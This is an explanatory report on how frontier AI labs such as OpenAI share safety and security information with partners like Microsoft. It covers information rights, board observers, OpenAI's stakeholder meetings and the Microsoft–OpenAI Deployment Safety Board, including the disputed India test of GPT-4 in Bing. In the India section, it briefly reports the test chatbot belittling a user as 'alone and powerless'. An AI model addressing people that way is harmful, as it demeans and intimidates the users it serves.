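# How frontier AI labs share safety and security information with their major partners

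## Partners, information rights and kinds of disclosure

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are expensive to train and run, and OpenAI and Anthropic in particular rely on other companies' money and computers. Those companies can learn about a model's dangers before the public does, as can some customers, rivals, testers and officials. The information can reach them in many ways, from a phone call to a seat on the board. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to strengthen work on safety and security. How much such arrangements can improve safety depends on who the partners are, what rights they hold and what kind of disclosure they get.

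### Who the partners are

The partners with the most money at stake sell computing power. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, examined three of these alliances in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By public accounts, Microsoft had then invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of that money returns to the investors, because the labs promised to spend billions on the investors' cloud services. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon has since said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would make it a backer of two competing labs.

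One partner can have several roles. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, it remains OpenAI's main cloud supplier and has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI's products also launch first on Microsoft's Azure cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft also keeps a 27% stake. The five published terms cover cloud services, licensing, revenue and shares, and none mentions safety information.

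Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own AI models, so each competes with the lab it funds. Lawyers who draft investors' rights generally try to keep sensitive information away from competitors.

The same three companies also act as distributors, selling business customers access to many developers' models through their cloud platforms. Large customers further down the chain build products on a lab's models. Snap, for instance, built its "My AI" chatbot on OpenAI's technology. A customer like this has a commercial contract and perhaps some influence, if it spends enough.

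Rival labs, outside evaluators and governments also receive safety information, though a lab doesn't usually depend on them for money or computing power. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, under a March 2025 agreement. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues for informing all of these groups, because a developer that learns of a new risk found elsewhere can revise its own safety rules, and officials need a detailed understanding of the risks, with help from independent experts, to reduce them.

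### The ladder of rights

The informal briefing is at the bottom. The lab decides what to say and when, and the partner can ask questions but cannot insist on answers. A stakeholder meeting of the kind OpenAI announced in 2024 is an informal briefing unless the partner has a contractual right to it.

Some partners have slightly broader rights. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and at least one in which the cloud company got advance notice of important decisions. The agency redacted the names and most of the details, so readers cannot tell whether any of those decisions concerned safety. Staff also noted that partners had used these rights to varying degrees.

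A contractual information right is firmer, since the holder can demand what the contract specifies. The usual template in the United States comes from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in young companies. Under it, investors commonly get annual accounts within 90 to 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within about 45 days, a table of who owns what, and a budget, according to MoFo's law firm guide *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*. Some also negotiate a right to request information about the company's business, prospects or corporate affairs. A safety test would have to fall under that last right, if it were covered at all. Nixon Peabody explains that the October 2025 version of the template makes clear that the company has no obligation to create new information, so an investor could ask for a test result but could not make the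 company run the test.

Large investors may also get an inspection right, which lets them look through the books and question the company's officers. Competitors typically get neither right under the template. The big AI partnerships have their own contracts, and FTC staff found that at least one required the lab to hand over financial and performance information. The examples in the staff report are commercial, such as customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.

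A board observer may attend board meetings and see board papers but may not vote. Observers are common in private companies. *Board Observers*, by Packin and Alon-Beck, cites an industry survey in which 82% of venture investors used them, and treats Microsoft's time as an observer at OpenAI as the prominent example. An observer can influence a board by asking awkward questions, and a company that wants its investor's goodwill has reason to listen.

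However, an observer at a Delaware company sees only what a contract allows, as Gasaway and Winter (2025) point out in *The Board Observer*. Most such contracts exclude legal advice, because sharing it with an observer would usually end the company's right to keep it confidential in litigation. Many also exclude trade secrets, especially where the investor might compete with the company, and the October 2025 template widened the exclusions for competitive harm and conflicts of interest. If a lab had a serious safety incident, lawyers would probably join the discussion early and the observer might well work for a rival, so the observer could easily miss the part of the meeting that matters most for safety.

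Delaware courts give directors with a voting seat more or less unrestricted access to company information. Directors also vote on the board's decisions, though a single vote may not change the outcome. But a director owes duties of care and loyalty to the company, so a partner's nominee cannot simply do what the partner wants. The duty of loyalty also generally includes keeping board business confidential.

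Competition law makes it hard for the big cloud companies to hold such seats. The Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute, bars a person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. Gasaway and Winter report that in January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued that the same bar should apply to board observers. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

The strongest of these rights is an approval right, which lets the holder stop or delay a particular action until it consents. Venture investors often have one through the directors they appoint. Nixon Peabody lists heavy borrowing, a change in the company's main business, and strategic partnerships as typical subjects, but not the release of a risky model.

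OpenAI has a body with this power over releases, but it is internal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained before she let OpenAI restructure. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can require safeguards and can halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, also attends the operating company's board meetings as an observer. He gets everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety and security information they are given. The rungs can therefore be held separately, since Kolter has no vote on that board but chairs a committee with more power over a release than any one of its directors has. The attorney general also got an information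 right of her own, to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The ladder describes formal rights, but partners may know much more than those rights suggest. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the two companies place engineers inside each other's teams. One company described those employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to core technology, in some cases with a right to test it. A partner that can test a lab's model can check the lab's safety claims without a board seat, if it has the staff and wants to do so.

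### What there is to tell

A partner may receive one kind of safety and security information but not another. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, lists the three kinds that the Forum's members exchange. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Labs learn about them mostly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Threats come from outsiders who try to gain access to a model or tamper with it, and information about them includes who the attackers are and how they work.

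Two other kinds of disclosure are reports of incidents, where something has actually gone wrong, and release plans, which cover which model will be released, when, with what safeguards and to which users. A partner may receive release plans for purely commercial reasons. In at least one partnership that FTC staff studied, the lab effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cloud company with a term like that presumably learns the release date in advance, but not necessarily the results of the safety tests.

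### Four kinds of disclosure

People often use "information sharing" for any way a lab passes on what it knows. The Forum's brief distinguishes three of these ways by timing, direction and purpose. It does not define public disclosure, so the entry below uses the ordinary meaning of that term.

| Kind | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing | Several parties give and receive | Shared learning and prevention |
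| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the harm and putting things right |
| Public disclosure | Whenever the publisher chooses or the law requires | From the publisher to everyone | Letting anyone read, quote and test a claim |

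Suppose a lab discovers a new jailbreak. It might warn other labs, which is information sharing. If someone then uses the jailbreak to cause harm that meets a legal definition, the lab may have to notify a regulator, which is incident reporting. As part of incident response, its engineers block the technique and may call the cloud company that hosts the model. If the lab publishes an account that anyone can read, that is public disclosure. A lab can do any one of these without the others. Selective disclosure means giving important information to chosen recipients first, or only to them.

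The Frontier Model Forum argues that mixing up these channels does damage, because sharing depends on trust and companies will say less if a frank warning to a rival might expose them to a penalty or a lawsuit. The brief recommends that reporting duties have precise thresholds, that voluntary sharing not accidentally trigger them, and that near misses go through the voluntary channel. This has some merit, since a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. But the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, and under this arrangement they would also decide what to say about near misses, so an authority might hear little about them. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides with the same title as the brief that it presented at a workshop of NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

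### Four questions for every channel

The names of these channels say little about what they do for safety. A "briefing" might include full test logs, and an "information right" might cover nothing except accounts. Four questions get at the difference:

1. Who learns what, and when?
2. Can they check it?
3. Can they act on it?
4. Does anyone outside learn of it?

The first question includes timing because a warning that arrives after release leaves fewer options. Checking requires access to the model or the evidence, and people who know what to look for. Acting can mean using a formal power to delay a release or taking a less formal step, such as declining to host the model. The last question matters because a partner usually has a financial stake in the lab, and if the partner keeps quiet, only an outsider can notice.

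An invented case shows why the first question isn't enough. A lab holds a monthly call with the cloud company that hosts its models. On one call, the lab's head of safety reports that the next model could not break into computer networks in any test, and that it will go on sale in three weeks. But the testers gave the model only ten minutes for each task, and with two hours it would have succeeded at most of them. The cloud company can't see the time limit because it has the result but not the logs. One of its engineers is suspicious, but her company has no right to delay the release, and a confidentiality clause prevents her from asking an outside expert. The model goes on sale on schedule, and the lab can truthfully say that it briefed its partner on safety beforehand. With the logs, the engineer could have found the mistake, but she would still have needed someone with the power to delay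 the release while the lab ran the test again.

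## OpenAI's stakeholder meetings with partners and investors

OpenAI announced its stakeholder meetings in July 2024 to replace Microsoft's observer seat on its board. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, Microsoft had pushed for the seat after OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft had wanted the seat as protection against being surprised again.

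### From Altman's dismissal to Microsoft's letter

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. These details come from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that drew on both companies' internal documents. The authority also found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

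Microsoft sided with Altman. Within two days it had hired him to lead a new research lab, and after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, it confirmed it would hire any who wanted to join. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board that kept only one of the old directors. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. But OpenAI's executives and staff had also pressed the board, so the CMA called Microsoft an influential actor in these events rather than their driver.

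Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a voting member of OpenAI's board. It never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. FTC staff also report that Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, eight months before the crisis.

After Altman's return, Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Isn't Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat* that the new board did not plan to seat investors' representatives either. They took this as a sign that the board would put safety practices ahead of investors' returns. In December 2023 Microsoft got the right to appoint a non-voting observer. *OpenAI's reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) describes the observer seat as Microsoft's insurance against more unpleasant surprises.

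Apple, which had not invested in OpenAI, nearly got an observer seat as well. In June 2024 it announced that Siri, its voice assistant, would be able to send questions to ChatGPT. Early in July, Bloomberg reported that Phil Schiller, who runs Apple's App Store, would become an observer. Meyer pointed out that the arrangement would put two old rivals in one boardroom while both were building competing assistants on OpenAI's models, and he expected that the observers would often have to leave the room.

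Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board with immediate effect in a letter it sent late on 9 July 2024, and Apple did not take one. The only reason Microsoft gave was that the new board had made "significant progress" over eight months. It said it was now confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer thought its limited role necessary.

The letter did not mention regulators, although several were examining the partnership. The CMA had opened its review in December 2023, the FTC was studying the big cloud companies' AI deals, and the European Union had said in June that it would take a fresh look. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer, told ABC News (*Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*) that it was not hard to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami, Amba Kak of the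 AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, called the announcement "subterfuge" that obscured the ties between large technology companies and AI start-ups.

Microsoft's stated reason for leaving, confidence in the board, may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Apple dropped out in the same week without having attended a meeting, or why OpenAI decided to have no observers at all. Pressure from regulators would explain all three decisions, and the awkwardness of having Microsoft and Apple in the room together would partly explain them. If regulators were the main reason, the companies had a motive to keep the new arrangement loose, because a partner with fewer formal rights looks less like an owner.

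### What the meetings offered instead

OpenAI said it would hold regular stakeholder meetings "to share progress on our mission and ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security" (Bass, *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, 2024). It said it would brief its partners Microsoft and Apple, and its investors Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, both venture capital firms. According to MacRumors, the meetings would be with Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer (*Apple drops OpenAI board observer role*, 2024). She had joined the month before, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

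Friar's role suggests that the meetings were at least partly about investor relations. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, more than $1 billion of it from Thrive, and a company about to ask investors for money has good reason to keep them informed. A finance chief would not normally be able to explain why a model had failed a test. Friar could have brought safety staff to the meetings, but OpenAI named none.

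The CMA's decision doesn't give the terms of Microsoft's observer seat, so the comparison below uses the terms that observers usually get.

| | Observer seat | Stakeholder meeting, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is across the table | The directors | The finance chief |
| Papers | Board papers, apart from what the contract excludes | None promised |
| Timing | Whenever the board meets, often before it decides | "Regular", with no interval given |
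| Agenda | The board's own business | Progress on OpenAI's mission; collaboration on safety and security |
| Confidentiality | Set by contract | Not stated |
| Standing to object | May speak but not vote | Not stated |

The most important difference for safety is that OpenAI chooses what a briefing covers. A board observer hears directors question the company's managers and can notice when the managers avoid a topic. If a safety test went badly and OpenAI left it off a briefing's agenda, a partner would have to know about the test already to ask about it.

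An observer seat might not have prevented the surprise that led to it, because a board that wanted to dismiss its chief executive without telling Microsoft could probably have sent the observer out of the room first. Directors may also speak less freely with a customer listening. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's*, quotes a retired public-company chair who had no objection to meeting customers on a defined topic for a defined time, but thought they had no place in the board's confidential discussions. Meyer considered stakeholder meetings far more sensible than observer seats.

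This is a fair argument about running a board, and it partly applies to safety too. A meeting on one defined topic could be better than an observer seat if the topic were, say, test results for the next model, and if partners could send engineers who understood them. OpenAI did not commit to anything so specific in its announcement. It set no frequency or standing agenda, and it did not say whether anyone would keep minutes or whether it would have to answer concerns that partners raised. OpenAI has since accepted firmer terms with state attorneys general, who are entitled to meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

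The reports from July 2024 establish that OpenAI promised the meetings, but not whether they took place or dealt with safety. Private briefings can go on for years without leaving a public trace. The CMA's decision of March 2025 records the end of Microsoft's observer seat and mentions "regular contact between senior decision-makers" at the two companies, but not stakeholder meetings. Lawsuits sometimes reveal more. Before the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from the case, which show how Microsoft's leaders handled crises and discussed deals in private. Only similar records, such as slides or minutes, could settle what OpenAI told its partners about safety.

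OpenAI has since had board observers again, but none from its partners. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, a member of its Safety and Security Committee, will join Zico Kolter as an observer on the operating company's board.

### What Microsoft can get by contract

Microsoft did not have to rely on the meetings. When it left the board, a company spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI, according to a January 2025 FTC staff report. Microsoft has a contractual right to some of that information, whereas Thrive and Apple could not insist on a better briefing unless they have similar contracts.

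It is hard to tell how much information Microsoft can demand from OpenAI. According to the CMA's decision, Microsoft benefits from disclosure obligations which "require OpenAI to disclose", but the CMA redacted the rest at the companies' request. It also redacted the description of a right that Microsoft has under the 2023 agreement governing its investment. So the public knows that OpenAI must give Microsoft some information, but not whether this includes the results of safety tests.

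More is known about Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. In June 2024, shortly before Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had been looking at the secret algorithms behind models like GPT-4, which he could do because Microsoft has intellectual property rights to OpenAI's software. Documents that FTC staff reviewed indicated that cloud companies would also get model specifications, development methods, and the processes for testing and deploying models. A partner would need that kind of access to catch a badly designed test.

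The terms changed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deal gave Microsoft its 27% stake, then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI must still share many of its research methods. But Microsoft gets the weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) and core architectural details only for production models, which are the ones OpenAI puts into use, and not for models that count as "research". Microsoft's licence has not been exclusive since April 2026.

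The line between research and production matters for safety because it affects how early Microsoft can examine a model. If an OpenAI model counts as research until shortly before its release, rather than becoming a production model months earlier, Microsoft would have little time to test it properly. Nolan does not say when a model's status changes or who decides.

The same deal shows that the companies can agree on outside verification when enough money depends on it. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it had defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Declaring AGI could have affected Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Nolan mentions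 no such panel for claims that a model is safe to release, although there too the lab knows more than its partner and has an interest in the answer.

### The dispute over o1

Microsoft did not always get what it asked for, despite its contractual rights. In autumn 2024, months after OpenAI had promised stronger collaboration, Suleyman and other senior people from both companies joined a video call. He wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how o1, their latest model, worked. The model goes through a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers a query. Suleyman was annoyed that OpenAI was not giving Microsoft documentation on how it had programmed o1 to do this.

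Aaron Holmes reported the exchange in The Information, a technology news site, citing someone who was on the call and two other Microsoft employees who knew about it. The sources seem to be from Microsoft's side, so OpenAI may have had reasons the report does not give. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its contract, because the CMA's published decision omits what OpenAI has to disclose.

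It's also unclear whether this dispute was about safety. Documentation on how o1 reasons would help a tester look for weaknesses, but it would also help a competitor build a similar model, and Suleyman was in charge of building Microsoft's own models. OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to protect a trade secret. Protecting trade secrets still limits oversight, because much of the information useful for checking a model is also useful for copying it. If OpenAI's largest investor couldn't get the documentation on a call with senior staff, a smaller partner presumably couldn't have gotten it at a stakeholder meeting.

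### Whether partners would use their influence for safety

A partner that learns of a danger still has to act on it, and Microsoft could certainly put pressure on OpenAI. UK merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, from control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft told the CMA that it had held material influence since 2019, which OpenAI at first denied. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, and it closed the case in March 2025 because it had no jurisdiction.

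Much of this influence came from computing power rather than from the board. For years OpenAI could train and run its models only on Microsoft's machines, and the CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to exert significant pressure. Microsoft could also affect OpenAI's deals with other companies. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

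The CMA found that Microsoft uses its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. These statements make it hard to assume that commercial influence automatically leads to safety oversight. They don't prove that Microsoft never pressed OpenAI on safety, since the CMA, as a competition authority, had no particular reason to look for that.

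Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI has also weakened. From January 2025 OpenAI could get more of its computing power elsewhere, and in the October 2025 deal Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity. A threat to withhold computing power or distribution is less effective when OpenAI has other suppliers and distributors. This is good for competition but makes it harder for any one partner to stop a release it thinks is dangerous.

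There is still a serious case for relying on partners. Microsoft would lose a lot of money if an OpenAI model caused a disaster, and it puts OpenAI's models into products that carry its own name. Microsoft can decline to offer a model to its customers, even if it cannot stop OpenAI from releasing that model. It also has security and engineering staff who can ask better questions than most outsiders. João Sedoc, a technology professor at New York University, told CNBC that Microsoft had more expertise and a longer history than OpenAI in thinking about safety across many fields, and that its absence from the board would have "some downside". But he welcomed its departure overall because Microsoft had a conflict of interest.

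A partner's financial interests, however, give it reasons both for and against caution. Delaying a model's release loses a partner money immediately, whereas a disaster may never happen, and much of the harm from one would fall on people who own no part of OpenAI or the partner. A partner therefore has more reason to worry about a fault that would embarrass it in front of its customers than about a small chance of very large harm to everyone else. Thrive and Khosla have the same financial interest in OpenAI's growth, but they have no cloud platform from which they could withhold a model.

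Rivalry between labs and their partners makes this worse. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and that one company worried in an internal document about cloud partners "cloning" research. Labs with such worries are likely to tell their partners less. A rival's objection to a release is also easier to dismiss, because the rival might gain from the delay. The conflict has not gone away. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* quotes Suleyman saying he wants Microsoft's models to be the best in the world at using the company's own programming tools.

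Partners also tend to keep what they learn to themselves. They usually receive it in confidence, and an investor that published a warning about OpenAI would reduce the value of its own shares. In June 2024, a month before OpenAI promised the meetings, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that these companies had only weak obligations to share some safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Briefing Microsoft or Khosla Ventures doesn't inform either group unless those firms pass the information on.

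The events of November 2023 are the best public evidence of how a partner behaves when a lab's overseers and managers are in conflict. CNBC described safety practices as central to the disagreement between Altman and the old board. Microsoft used its influence to help Altman return. The board had told Microsoft almost nothing, and OpenAI's staff also wanted Altman back, so Microsoft's support for him is not fair grounds for concluding that it ignored a safety warning. But the CMA found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board during those days and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior OpenAI staff, so it heard mostly from one side of the dispute. A stakeholder meeting with the finance chief has the same weakness, because partners would again be hearing from management.

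## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board three years before OpenAI announced its stakeholder meetings. The board is a joint body that reviews the companies' most capable models before release. A partner on the board can read the evidence itself, rather than hear a summary as partners do at stakeholder meetings, while there is still time to hold a model back. This makes it the strongest publicly known safety channel between a lab and a partner. It failed at least once, when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on people in India without the board's approval.

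### How a review works

Most public information about the board comes from Microsoft itself. In a statement dated 26 October 2023, Microsoft (2023) set out its safety policies for the UK government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety. The process, as Microsoft described it, dates from 2021 and runs roughly as follows:

1. The two companies agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which includes building it into a product.
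2. Their staff write detailed papers on how they looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. The papers cover adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations "as appropriate".
3. The board reviews the model. Part of its job is "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do.
4. Microsoft then runs a separate review of the finished product.

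Microsoft reviews the product separately because a product can behave differently from the model inside it. In Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, Microsoft added content filters, links to sources and a cap on exchanges per session. A review of GPT-4 alone could not have tested these.

Microsoft said it had used the joint process on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

The papers are a big improvement on a briefing. On a joint board, the engineer in the invented monthly call could have seen the ten-minute limit and asked for a longer test. Microsoft can review OpenAI's plans for a model, and OpenAI can also review Microsoft's, because "downstream deployment" includes Microsoft's products.

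It is harder to tell how much power the board has. Microsoft's description of the process covers reviews but not refusals. A critic of the board and a Microsoft spokesman have since referred to its "approval", so it probably had some power to approve releases. But the companies have not published the board's members, voting rules or records, or the thresholds themselves. Each company has a veto if a release needs the consent of both, but if a majority decides and OpenAI has most of the seats, Microsoft can be outvoted and gets little more than detailed information from the board.

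Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, thought that the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The board may have approved everything, or teams may have fixed problems before a review because they knew it was coming. A list of the board's decisions and the changes it asked for would help to distinguish between these explanations.

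### The test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing with users in India, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported three months later. Some of these users soon complained on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. In replies quoted by Fortune (2023), the chatbot called one of them, named Gupta, "alone and powerless" and claimed that nobody would listen to a complaint.

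Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023, and users elsewhere saw similar behaviour. The company then limited conversations to five turns. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and a co-chair of its Responsible AI Council, told a journalist who had had a disturbing conversation with the chatbot that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Scott has a point, since a trial with a small group of users can expose faults that professional testers miss. But the trial in India had exposed this fault more than two months before the wider launch. Either the complaints did not reach the people preparing the launch, or they did not fix the problem in time. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* pointed out that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

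Kokotajlo connected the safety board to the India test in June 2024, when he spoke to the New York Times. In the Times report, which the NZ Herald also carried, he said that some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot had contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the chatbot out more broadly.

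Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company was proud of its safety record but did not address the test.

Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, and he was campaigning for regulation at the time. But he had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he stood to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it would drop such clauses and had never taken back anyone's shares. Such clauses may also help explain why the claim took a year and a half to come out.

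With one former employee's account and a flat denial from Microsoft, the story didn't go far. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed. It described the Bing episode as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and noted the denial.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI in the New Yorker, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022 without clearance from the joint board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Despite the earlier denial, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing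 in India.

Press accounts disagree about when Microsoft confirmed it. Madhyamam puts the confirmation after the New Yorker's investigation, which would mean the denial stood for almost two years. Microsoft may well have confirmed it earlier, since Madhyamam's short summary is weak evidence for the timing.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed which model it had used but did not confirm that it had skipped the approval. However, the only approval Shaw had mentioned was for a release in early 2023, so a test in 2022 would have come before it.

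People also confuse the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company. In Kokotajlo's account, the Deployment Safety Board learned of the test from reports about Bing's odd behaviour. The board of directors found out through one of its members, Tasha McCauley, who heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting.

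The summary doesn't establish that Altman knew about the test, so it doesn't show that he was hiding it. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leadership was not told of it at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's staff advised against a proposal and then either did not hear that Microsoft had gone ahead or did not tell leadership. In either case, an OpenAI director learned of the model's first use by the public through a chance conversation.

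Microsoft's 2023 statement to the UK government was also incomplete. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the joint review. It also described at some length how Microsoft had prepared Bing Chat for a limited preview, including adversarial testing with OpenAI, but that description omitted the test in India. The claim about GPT-4 could be true, because the model may have passed a review in early 2023, but an official who read the statement would have had no reason to suspect that people had been using the model months before.

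Shaw's word "predecessor" is also odd, because Microsoft had told the UK government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The board may have taken its present form only after the test, in which case Microsoft might argue that the rules were less clear in 2022. The board's records would show when it took that form, but they are private.

### OpenAI's warning about Bing

The wider launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 caused a second disagreement. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI said it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange responses. Microsoft went ahead with the launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite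 warnings from OpenAI* gives the same account of the Journal's story.

OpenAI asked for more time before the Bing launch, but Microsoft wanted to go ahead, even though its name was on the product. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in search, where a new chatbot could win it users, and a few weeks' delay would clearly have set back that effort. People who argue for relying on partners usually assume the reverse, that the lab is in a hurry and the partner is worried about its reputation.

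OpenAI also would have benefited commercially from a later Bing launch. It had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". OpenAI's commercial interest gave Microsoft a reason to discount its warning, although Bing did give the strange responses OpenAI had warned about.

It isn't clear how this warning fits with Shaw's statement that the board, or its predecessor, approved the release in early 2023. OpenAI's representatives may have approved it with reservations, or thought a limited preview was safe enough while colleagues outside the board disagreed. OpenAI may also have had no veto. If it had one and thought the chatbot wasn't ready, it could have refused consent instead of giving a warning that Microsoft was free to ignore.

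The Journal also reported that only a few teams inside Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, and that some Microsoft researchers complained about this. A company can therefore have the right to examine a model without its safety staff being able to do so. If the teams with access were mostly the ones building products, the people best placed to find a fault also had launch dates to meet.

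### What Altman told the directors

The board's approval is useful to outsiders only if they can trust what they hear about it. Three people who worked closely with Altman have questioned what he said about the board's decisions.

McCauley testified about this in a video deposition for Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. According to Courthouse News, she said Altman had once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, when only one had. She cited this as one of the smaller interactions that made her doubt whether she could trust him. McCauley was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so she had an interest in defending that decision, though she was testifying under oath.

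The New Yorker's investigation contains a similar story, possibly about the same meeting. Altman assured the directors that the safety board had approved features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, another of the directors who later dismissed him, asked for the documents, which showed that the safety board had not approved some of those features.

Toner could check Altman's assurance because the approvals were documented and, as a director, she had a right to see company records. If Thrive or Khosla Ventures had heard the same assurance at a stakeholder meeting, they would have had no obvious way to test it. Microsoft's representatives on the joint board presumably knew which models had come before it, so Microsoft could have corrected a false statement made to OpenAI's directors, but only if it knew what Altman had told them.

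Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared another model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

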